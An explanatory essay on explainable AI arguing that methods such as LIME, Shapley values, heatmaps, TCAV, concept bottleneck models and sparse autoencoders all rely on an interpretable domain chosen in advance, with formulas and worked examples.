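# Why explaining a black-box model requires choosing an interpretable domain first

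## What is an interpretable domain, and what is the problem with fixing one?

Explainable AI is research that tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. For example, someone may want to know what led a bank's model to refuse a loan or a hospital's model to flag a scan. The explanation has to use terms that this person already understands, such as entries on the loan application, regions of the scan, named properties, or English sentences. A set of such terms is called an interpretable domain. A domain made up of separate named items, such as words or concepts, is called a vocabulary. The choice of domain limits what an explanation can express, and researchers have no agreed way to check whether they chose well.

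### Black-box models

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior) come from training on examples. A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, computes something like a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear step, and passes on the result. Each step is easy to follow, but a large network has far too many for a person to trace, and nobody wrote them down as rules. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, compared making such a model to growing it.

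*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black-box model as one whose inputs and outputs people can observe while the mapping between them stays unknown or too complex to follow. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that people also use "black box" for a function that a company keeps proprietary. A company can end that kind of secrecy by publishing the formula, but publishing the parameters of a large neural network gives readers an enormous list of numbers that does little to help them understand the model.

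In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) treat a model's parameter values and the equations that connect them as plain facts. But people lack a mapping from those facts to the notions they care about, such as whether a classifier relied on the chicken in an image or on the background behind it.

Some researchers deal with this by taking the finished model as given and explaining it, which is called post-hoc explanation. Others build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules.

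Rudin argues for readable models wherever the stakes are high. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and she reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes is equally accurate. Other results are less favorable to her position. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black-box model and 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per input. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Predictors built from explanations of the black-box model lost little of its accuracy.

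A readable model still needs an interpretable domain. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that if every part of a model is to have an intuitive explanation, the inputs must have one too. That rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, however simple their arithmetic. Rudin's claim that simple and complex models differ little in accuracy has a similar condition, that the data come with "naturally meaningful features." In those cases someone has already found a good set of terms. Photographs and raw text rarely come with such features.

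### Two definitions from 2017

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), a tutorial on post-hoc methods, defines both interpretation and explanation in terms of an interpretable domain. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into "a domain that the human can make sense of." An explanation is the collection of features of that domain that contributed to a decision for a given example.

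Suppose a network sorts photographs into classes, one of which is "boat." Inside the network, the class is a neuron in the top layer, which holds a number and offers nothing to look at. To interpret it, a researcher can search for an image *x* that makes the network as confident as possible that it shows a boat:

max over *x* of: log *p*(boat | *x*) − λ‖*x*‖²

The first term rewards the network's confidence. The second penalizes images with large pixel values, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The result is a prototype, an image that represents the class.

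To explain a single decision, the researcher starts from one photograph that the network classified as a boat and gives every pixel *i* a relevance score *R*ᵢ. In relevance propagation, one of the methods in the tutorial, the scores of all the pixels add up to the network's output *f*(*x*):

*f*(*x*) = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_d

Coloring the pixels by score produces a heatmap. The equation constrains the scores but does not determine what should be scored. Montavon and colleagues allow explanations in terms of whole regions, single pixels, or the separate color components of each pixel. So a researcher who has settled on "images" still has to choose the units.

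The tutorial gives images and texts as examples of interpretable domains, since a person can look at an image and read a text. Its examples of uninterpretable domains are abstract vector spaces, such as word embeddings (which represent each word as a list of numbers), and undocumented inputs, such as sequences of unknown words or symbols. The tutorial offers no criterion for telling the two kinds of domain apart.

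It is hard to give a criterion for which domains are interpretable. A digital image is also a list of numbers, which people can read only when a screen turns the numbers into colors and a sighted person looks at it. A text is a sequence of unknown words to anyone who does not know the language. Montavon and colleagues report that the prototypes produced by the formula above tend to be mostly gray images with a few edges and patches of color. The network classifies them confidently, but they often look unnatural to people. Images count as an interpretable domain, yet a viewer may make little sense of these.

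Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018) objected to the 2017 definition in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*. They observed that human interpretation usually runs in the opposite direction, from something concrete, like a picture, to something abstract, like its meaning. They also defined "interpretable" relative to a bearer, the person, group or machine that does the interpreting. In their definition, information is interpretable by a bearer if that bearer can assign it a meaning. This makes clear that interpretability depends on the particular reader, which the phrase "the human" in the 2017 definition obscures, but it provides no way to find out which inputs a given reader can interpret.

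### The red sports car

An explanation made of pixels can leave people unable to tell what a model responds to, even if they undoubtedly understand images. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, imagine a black-box model that tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive." A heatmap shows that the pixels that mattered most lie on the car, but a viewer cannot tell from this whether the model responded to the image containing a car, the car being red, or the car being sporty.

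The same heatmap is compatible with a model that responds to red, to cars, or to sportiness, but these three models would classify other photographs differently. A model that responds to red should also tag a red fire engine as positive. One that responds to cars should tag a gray family sedan as positive, while one that responds to sportiness should not.

Real networks produce the same ambiguity. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined how a network classified a bird, the Northern Flicker. The heatmap highlighted the black eye and a red stripe on the head but did not show whether color or shape had been decisive. Heatmaps for other bird species also almost always highlighted the head or upper body. Rudin gives a more extreme case, in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse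 flute" look essentially the same on a single photograph of a dog.

The usual remedy is to explain in terms of concepts, which are named properties such as "red" or "striped" that an input can have to some degree. Achtibat and colleagues traced relevance through individual channels inside the network and collected example images for each channel. They reported that "red spot" and "black eyes" mattered for the Flicker, but noted that they chose those names from their subjective understanding of the example images. Using concepts therefore reduces the ambiguity about pixels, but someone has to choose the vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues propose a formal account of what makes such a vocabulary interpretable.

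### The problem as Cope and McBurney put it

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, write that interpretability techniques depend above all on someone fixing an interpretable domain, which then supplies the terms of the explanations. They see two challenges in fixing a domain. There are no formal procedures for determining whether a domain is interpretable, and a domain may be interpretable only to some agents or only in some contexts.

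These difficulties are independent of each other. Even if everyone had the same knowledge and used words in the same way, a researcher who wanted to explain the sports-car decision with the vocabulary "red, car, sporty" would have no procedure for showing that the list is interpretable, and could only try it out on people. If a reliable procedure did exist, its result could still depend on the recipient and the setting. An insurer may take "sporty" to refer to engine power and a designer to the shape of the body, so the procedure would have to account for who wants the explanation and why.

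The passage is a brief remark in the related-literature section of a short workshop paper. Cope and McBurney give no example and no argument for it, and they move on at once to their own subject, a measure of how much an explanation improves the recipient's understanding. Any case for their claim therefore has to draw on other people's work. What they do supply is a useful pair of terms. The explainer is the agent that gives an explanation and the explainee is the agent that receives it, and either may be a person or a machine. (Palacio and colleagues disagree on the last point. For them, an explanation that only a machine consumes is part of a verification system.)

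Work spanning a decade supports the claim that no formal procedure exists. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning." Rudin holds that it can never have a single definition, because what counts as interpretable differs between applications. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues still described the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026). Their theory begins by specifying a target user with a fixed vocabulary, so someone must settle the domain before the mathematics can start.

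A 2026 dispute showed that whether a neuron seems interpretable can depend on the terms used to describe it. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in a blog post that neural networks may be easier to understand than most of his colleagues believe. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, one of his examples is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cats and cars. Described in terms of objects, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated things, but Cammarata describes it as responding to a single V shape that cats and cars have in common.

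Not everyone accepts the larger conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that South African experts regard the findings as unverified. One neuron in an old network cannot show how understandable today's models are, but it is a good example of how a component that looks opaque in one vocabulary may look simple in another.

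### Understandable, faithful and useful

Discussions of explanation often mix three separate questions: whether the person receiving an explanation understands its terms, whether it is true of the model, and whether it helps anyone do anything. Cope and McBurney's two difficulties concern the first question. An interpretable domain does not guarantee that an explanation is true of the model or useful.

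In the sports car example, if the model actually responds to red, the explanation "It is positive because the car is sporty" is easy to understand but false. A printout of every parameter describes the model accurately, but no one can understand it.

An explanation that is true of the model is usually called faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. Plausibility differs slightly from understanding, since a person can understand an explanation and still find it absurd. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. They worry most about explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness.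 Their example is a judge who takes a convincing explanation of a risk score to be the real basis for the score.

Rudin's discussion of COMPAS shows how an explanation in familiar terms can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe its computation. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race among its variables, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation that uses race can predict COMPAS's outputs fairly well even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Agreement on outputs is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the same terms as its explanation.

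The reverse failure can occur even when the explanation is in words. In a natural language autoencoder, one network turns another model's activation (the list of numbers it holds at one layer while processing an input) into text, and a second network rebuilds the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two networks could in principle learn a private code, in which ordinary words stand for directions in the space of activations. The second network could then rebuild the activation perfectly from text that is meaningless to a human reader.

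Experiments also suggest that faithfulness needs to be measured separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared ways of training image models to rely on the intended evidence rather than misleading shortcuts. Some methods improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their faithfulness. Another made models more robust to changes in the shortcut but lowered the faithfulness score. These results come from a controlled setting, but they show that one property can improve while another gets worse.

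An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

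Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues maintain in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems to conflict with this case, but the two positions can be compatible, depending on how the user acts on the explanation. In the imaginary system, the highlights work as a signal of whether to trust the answer, but a user who edited the highlighted words to change the model's output would have no reason to expect success. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a faithful explanation may be too technical to help with the task at hand. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, accordingly requires a method to specify its intended audience, and still calls for studies of whether recipients can do the task.

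The three questions need different kinds of evidence. Researchers have to test people to find out whether they understand a set of terms or can use it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of explanation quality, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

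## Where does each explanation method rely on a domain chosen in advance?

Most widely used explanation methods have an identifiable step where the interpretable domain comes in, though Cope and McBurney gave no example of a technique that needs a fixed one. Someone supplies a set of terms, and the method then calculates how much each term matters. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, observe that a person usually defines the procedure that turns raw data into understandable terms, and that researchers often reuse a procedure from earlier work without asking whether it suits the problem.

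### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the way the black-box model behaves on similar inputs. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels. A list with one entry per patch now stands for the photograph, and every entry is 1, for "on."
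2. LIME makes many altered copies. In each copy it switches a random selection of patches off, which means setting their entries to 0 and graying them out in the picture.
3. It runs the black-box model *f* on every altered copy *z* and records the output *f*(*z*).
4. It gives each copy a weight, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original *x*, and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Copies that resemble the original count most.
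5. It fits a linear model *g* to the on/off lists *z*′ by minimizing the sum of π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², and allows at most *K* patches to have a nonzero weight in *g*.

The explanation consists of those *K* patches and their weights. For text, the entries stand for words, and switching a word off deletes it.

Step 1 sets the domain, and the later steps don't change the patches. LIME's general formula includes a penalty on the simple model, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability." Limiting the explanation to ten patches keeps it short but doesn't ensure that a viewer would recognize any of them. Sokol and Flach point out that the usual segmentation programs follow edges in the picture, so the patches may not match anything meaningful to a person. Segmenting by object or letting users draw the patches appears to work better.

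Someone also has to decide what it means for a feature to be "off." LIME can delete a word from a sentence, but an image classifier cannot process a photograph with a hole in it, so LIME fills the patch with a plain color. In a table of numbers, the usual approach is to divide a column such as age into ranges and treat "off" as "in some other range." The choice of ranges therefore determines which differences in age the explanation can show.

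When the terms suit the problem, LIME can be very informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting," "Host" and "Re," which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A list of words was a good way to expose this problem because the classifier was wrongly relying on particular words.

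Their other example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro." The brown tint covers the entire picture, so no list of present or absent patches can explain the label. A person could state the model's rule in one short sentence, but the rule cannot be expressed in the chosen domain of patches.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the payoff of a cooperative game among the players according to what each contributes. In explainable AI, the payoff is the model's output and the players are pieces of the input. Player *i* receives

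φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

where *F* is the set of all players, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out player *i*. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when *i* joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that φᵢ equals the average change over all the orders in which the players could join.

In an invented example, a model scores how positive a restaurant review is. It gives 0.5 to an empty review, 0.4 to "not," 0.9 to "good" and 0.1 to "not good." If the two words are the players, "not" changes the score by −0.1 when it joins first and by −0.8 when it joins second, so its share is the average, −0.45. "Good" changes the score by +0.4 when it joins first and by −0.3 when it joins second, so its share is +0.05. The shares sum to −0.4, the change from 0.5 for the empty review to 0.1 for "not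 good."

An analyst could also treat the phrase "not good" as one player. That player would get the whole −0.4, and "good" would have no separate share. The formula works for either choice because it takes *F* as given and doesn't specify how to choose it.

The proof that Shapley values are unique assumes a domain chosen in advance, which matters because people sometimes cite them as the one correct way to assign credit. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the popular method SHAP, proves that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the shares add up to the model's output, absent pieces of the input get nothing, and a piece's share never falls when the model changes in a way that keeps or increases that piece's contribution. The theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping," so someone must first choose which pieces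 of the input can be on or off, and what the model receives when a piece is off. In a forerunner of SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), each piece can be one input value or a group of values.

SHAP handles an absent input by averaging the model's output over the values that input might have had, given the inputs that are present. Analysts often simplify the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent.

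Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's explanations have the same form as SHAP's, a constant plus one contribution for each item that is on. LIME's procedure yields Shapley values with a particular choice of weights in step 4, but not with the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues picked by rule of thumb. The two methods can therefore assign different contributions, but both require the same kind of list of items.

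### Heatmaps

Heatmap methods appear to avoid choosing a domain, because they score the input variables the model already has. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, which gives pixel *i* the score (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)², measuring how strongly the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Montavon and colleagues note that these scores show what would make a picture more or less like a car, when the viewer probably wanted to know what makes it a car.

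Relevance propagation divides up the output itself. It begins with the output score and works backward through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron *k* hands its relevance *R*ₖ down to the neurons *j* in the layer below that contributed to it, and the amounts it hands down must add up to what it had:

Σⱼ *R*ⱼ←ₖ = *R*ₖ

A neuron in the lower layer adds up the relevance it receives and passes on the total. The total relevance doesn't change between layers, so the scores sum to *f*(*x*) at every layer, including the pixels.

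Mathematically, a researcher could stop halfway and present the relevance of 500 neurons in the middle of the network. Researchers continue to the input because they assume that people can read the input but not the middle. Heatmaps therefore rely on the input as their domain. This is easy to miss because whoever designed the model's input format chose that domain long before anyone wanted an explanation.

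A model's raw inputs often differ from the terms researchers use to explain it. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) lists both for several fields. Language models receive word embeddings, and researchers explain them in words. Models in biology receive long sequences, and researchers explain them in motifs, which are recurring patterns with a known role. In such cases the analyst has to combine the scores of the raw inputs into larger units.

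Even with photographs, an analyst has to make some choice of domain. To score a pixel, the analyst adds up the scores of its color components. Montavon and colleagues also describe a study that pooled the scores into two regions, a box around the object and the rest of the picture, to measure how much a model relied on the background. These regions suit that purpose, but they did not come from the network.

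### TCAV

Pixels and patches cannot separate a car's redness from its shape, so other methods use concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that lets the user define a concept by collecting pictures of it.

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras. The user gathers pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. In some of the experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. TCAV runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the striped activations from the random ones. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the vector *v* perpendicular to it, pointing toward the striped side, represents the concept.

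For each zebra photograph *x*, TCAV then computes a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *a*(*x*) is the photograph's activation at that layer, and *h* is the part of the network that turns the activation into a score for "zebra." *S*(*x*) is positive if moving the activation slightly toward "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive, so a TCAV score of 0.9 would mean that the move raises the zebra score for 90% of them. The TCAV score doesn't measure how much the zebra score rises, because it uses only the sign of *S*(*x*).

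The user supplies the domain at the first step by choosing the pictures and naming the concept. This gives the user far more control than a heatmap does, but Kim and colleagues warn that any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce a direction. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

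That test filters out directions that arise by chance, but it cannot show that a direction matches its name. When Kim and colleagues made a direction from pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. A user who read that "CEO" influenced a prediction might think of the job, even though the direction could largely reflect clothing. A stable TCAV score therefore does not guarantee concept alignment, in which a concept's name refers to the same thing for a person as it does in the model.

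### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV tests a trained network for concepts it may never have learned, whereas a concept bottleneck model is built to predict them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the model into two parts. The first, *g*, predicts a fixed list of concepts from an input *x*. The second, *f*, uses only those predictions to produce the final answer, *f*(*g*(*x*)).

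They built one such model to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of birds from 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape. Every training example needs a label for the final answer *y* and also for each concept *c*ⱼ. When both parts train together, training minimizes the sum over all examples of

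*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

where *L* and *L*ⱼ measure errors in the answer and in concept *j*, and λ sets how much the concept errors matter. The second term pulls each unit in the bottleneck toward the concept that it is supposed to represent. At λ = 0 the concept labels would have no influence, and the result would be an ordinary network.

This structure lets people intervene. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that entry and the model will revise its grade. The structure did not reduce accuracy on knees, where the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on the grading scale, against 0.441 for a standard network. On birds, the jointly trained model got 19.9% of the photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and about 24% for versions that trained the two parts separately.

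The knee model started with an unusually good vocabulary, since radiologists already use those 10 variables to grade arthritis. The bird attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for all crows. This is a sensible way to clean up the data, but it makes "black wings" a fact about the species, so an explanation that mentions it may not describe the bird in the photograph.

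An ordinary network would not have supplied this vocabulary. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird attributes off a standard network with a linear classifier, they got 9.3% wrong, about three times the error rate of the bottleneck models. The first part of a bottleneck model is still a deep network, though, so a doctor can see that the model predicted a bone spur but not how it got there from the pixels.

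### Sparse autoencoders

The methods discussed so far start with terms that people are supposed to know and relate the model to them. Sparse autoencoders instead extract items from the model first, and people then try to understand those items.

The motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by assigning them to overlapping directions in the space of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover such directions from small language models. Their autoencoder takes an activation *x* and computes a list of coefficients,

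*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

where *M* and *b* are learned parameters and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary features, *x̂* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f*ᵢ is a direction, stored as a row of *M*. Training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α Σᵢ |*c*ᵢ|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero, so only a few features describe each activation.

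Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature, though researchers hope that sparse features will be readable. Current versions don't measure this either. For example, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a second term that counts the nonzero coefficients. They set targets of 80 or 160 active features out of roughly 16,000 or 65,000.

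The readable description of a feature comes later. Cunningham and colleagues gave a language model passages of text on which a feature was active and had it write a description. The language model then used this description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. They scored the feature by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This is a simulation test, which measures whether someone with the explanation can predict what the model being explained, or one of its parts, will do.

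The first five features in one dictionary are a fair sample of the results because their order is arbitrary. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a description centered on the number 5 scored 0.57. Parts of personal names, especially last names, scored 0.33, and legal terms scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description was useless for prediction. On average, the features scored better than single neurons and several other ways of dividing up the activations, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

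A meaningful feature can still get a low score. The language model that wrote the labels was poor at spotting some patterns, such as those that depend on the previous or next word. There may also be no short English phrase that fits the feature. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that responds to certain apostrophes, another for those in words like "we'll," and a third for those in words like "don't," but English has only one ordinary word for all of them.

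People who use such a dictionary tend to choose the concepts they look for in advance. He et al., for example, started with the concept of refusal and wanted to find features that make a model refuse requests. They wrote a request for help with hacking and a refusal to go with it, then looked for features that were often and strongly active on the refusal. To measure success, they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a prepared list, such as "I'm sorry."

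Sparse autoencoders fit Cope and McBurney's description only in part, because nobody picks the individual features in advance, although researchers do choose the layer, the size of the dictionary and the degree of sparsity. But an unlabeled feature is just a list of numbers, so it explains something to a person only after someone describes it in a domain that the person understands. So far, that domain has mostly been English.

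### Is a full mechanistic description an exception?

The strongest objection to the claim comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how networks compute. One could argue that LIME and TCAV need outside terms because they only approximate the model or probe it for particular concepts. An exact account of every step would describe the model as it is, with no domain to choose. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) discusses a version of this view, in which the ideal is an exact description with as little abstraction as possible.

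A trained network's weights already describe it exactly. Yet in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) report that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog, even though they could compute any activation in it. In their view, researchers lack an "intermediate language" that would let people write a working network without training one.

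Researchers can reasonably treat the weights as raw material and produce a mechanistic description by analyzing them, but that analysis consists largely of grouping parts and naming them. Hewitt and colleagues list some of the levels at which someone could describe a network: layers, circuits, individual units, the code, the silicon and the atoms. Even ruling out atoms, which nobody would use to study intelligence, means choosing the terms of the description.

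The size of a description is only part of what makes it hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues consider the Linux source code interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer. Unlike a file of weights, the code is divided into functions that programmers named, so a reader can look up what each one is for.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a careful enough analysis would reveal a single correct grouping. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They defined an explanation as a circuit (a part of the network) together with a mapping from the circuit's activations to the variables of a simple algorithm.

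In the tiny network that Méloux and colleagues studied, many different circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, each assigning different logic gates to the same neurons. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. They found each algorithm in more than one place, and both passed a strict test: changing a variable in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. So even with complete access to the network, they could not determine a single correct way to group and name its parts. They had also fixed a domain before they started, because they built all the candidates from logic gates with values of 0 and 1.

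Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control the network. That seems right, but it does not support the objection, because someone still has to choose one of those explanations.

### Models small enough to follow

The objection is stronger for very simple models. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, gives some idea of how far that claim applies. One family of these networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

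The smallest network has 10 parameters and only has to pick the smaller of two numbers. It fails about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers showed that the difference between its two output scores always has the form *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs. The positive numbers *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. The researchers checked each region and derived an error rate very close to the measured one. They could also write a similar network by hand, with every weight 1 or −1, that never fails. This meets the standard that Lillicrap and Kording set for an intermediate language.

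The explanation uses numbers, inequalities and slopes. It still relies on an interpretable domain, because a reader who does not know what a slope is would be lost. But choosing that domain takes no effort and no new vocabulary, because the task itself is about which number is larger.

This stops working at a surprisingly small size. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and they are less sure that they understand it fully. The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers. Checking every region was impractical, so they searched for "features." They found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it. Several others track a "leave-one-out maximum," the largest number when one position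 is ignored. These features are names people gave to groups of calculations, and the researchers needed them in a network millions of times smaller than a modern language model. Even with them, the researchers could not account for most of the 16 hidden neurons.

ARC also avoids the problem by leaving the reader out of its definition. It defines an explanation of a model as an estimate of how well the model performs, calculated from its structure instead of from trial runs. A computer could produce and check such an estimate without any person following it, and ARC remarks that "interpretability" may not be the best word for this. Cope and McBurney allow the explainee to be a machine, and the raw weights might well be an interpretable domain for a machine that can check such estimates. When the explainee is a person, someone still has to supply the terms of the explanation, but methods differ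 a lot in who does this and when.

| Method | Interpretable domain | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Image patches, words, or ranges of a number | The user, or whoever wrote the default settings | Before LIME alters the input |
| Shapley values | The "players," which are single inputs or groups of inputs | The analyst, who also decides what replaces an absent player | Before the calculation |
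| Heatmaps | Input variables, often pooled into pixels, words or regions | The model's designer, and the analyst who pools the scores | At the model's design, with pooling after scoring |
| TCAV | Named concepts with example pictures | The user | After the model's training, before scoring |
| Concept bottleneck models | A fixed list of concepts | Specialists and annotators | Before the model's training |
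| Sparse autoencoders | Short descriptions of dictionary features, usually in English | A language model or a researcher | After the autoencoder's training |
| Full mechanistic description | Named groups of neurons and calculations, or plain arithmetic in the smallest models | The researchers | During the analysis |

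## How much does an explanation change when only the domain changes?

An explanation can change a lot even when the model, the input and the method stay the same. Shapley values are a good example because a small case can be worked out exactly by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model adds 12 points to an applicant's score if she has a steady job (*c*) together with savings (*a*), a guarantor (*b*) or both. Otherwise it adds nothing. This applicant has all three. Her Shapley values are the average of what each item adds over the six orders in which the items could join:

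| Order | *a* (savings) adds | *b* (guarantor) adds | *c* (job) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The job gets 8 points, twice as much as savings and the guarantor together.

Now suppose the analyst merges savings and the guarantor into one item, "financial backing," which is either wholly present or wholly absent. The job and backing can then join in only two orders. In each order, the second to join adds 12, so the two now get equal credit of 6 each.

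The model, the applicant, her 12 points and the Shapley formula are the same in both domains. The job gets the credit whenever it joins after some backing. This happens in four of the six orders when the two kinds of backing join separately, but in only one of the two orders when they join as a unit.

An analyst could avoid the jump by adding up the separate shares and reporting 4 for backing. *groupShapley* (2021), which computes Shapley values for groups of inputs, argues that there is no reason to prefer such sums, because in general they are not proper Shapley values for the groups. The Owen value is a compromise that applies the Shapley calculation first between groups and then within them, as *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes. Here it gives savings 3, the guarantor 3 and the job 6. Each item keeps its own score, but the scores still depend on how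 the analyst grouped the items.

A different rule for sharing credit would not solve the problem in general. In *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) studied whether players such as firms or labor unions could gain by merging or splitting. They proved that no rule that hands out the whole total and ignores the players' names will always give a merged group the sum of its members' former shares. Even equal division fails, since it would give each of our three items 4 points but backing and the job 6 each after the merger, so the merged item would get 6 points instead of 8.

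### Image patches and the color that hides them

LIME normally hides an image patch by filling it with its average color. Sokol and Flach found that this can hide very little. In their example, a classifier gave a photograph an 84% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When they divided the photograph into 11 patches and hid all but one, the probability fell only to 78% with average colors, but to 56% with a different random color for each patch and to 15% with black.

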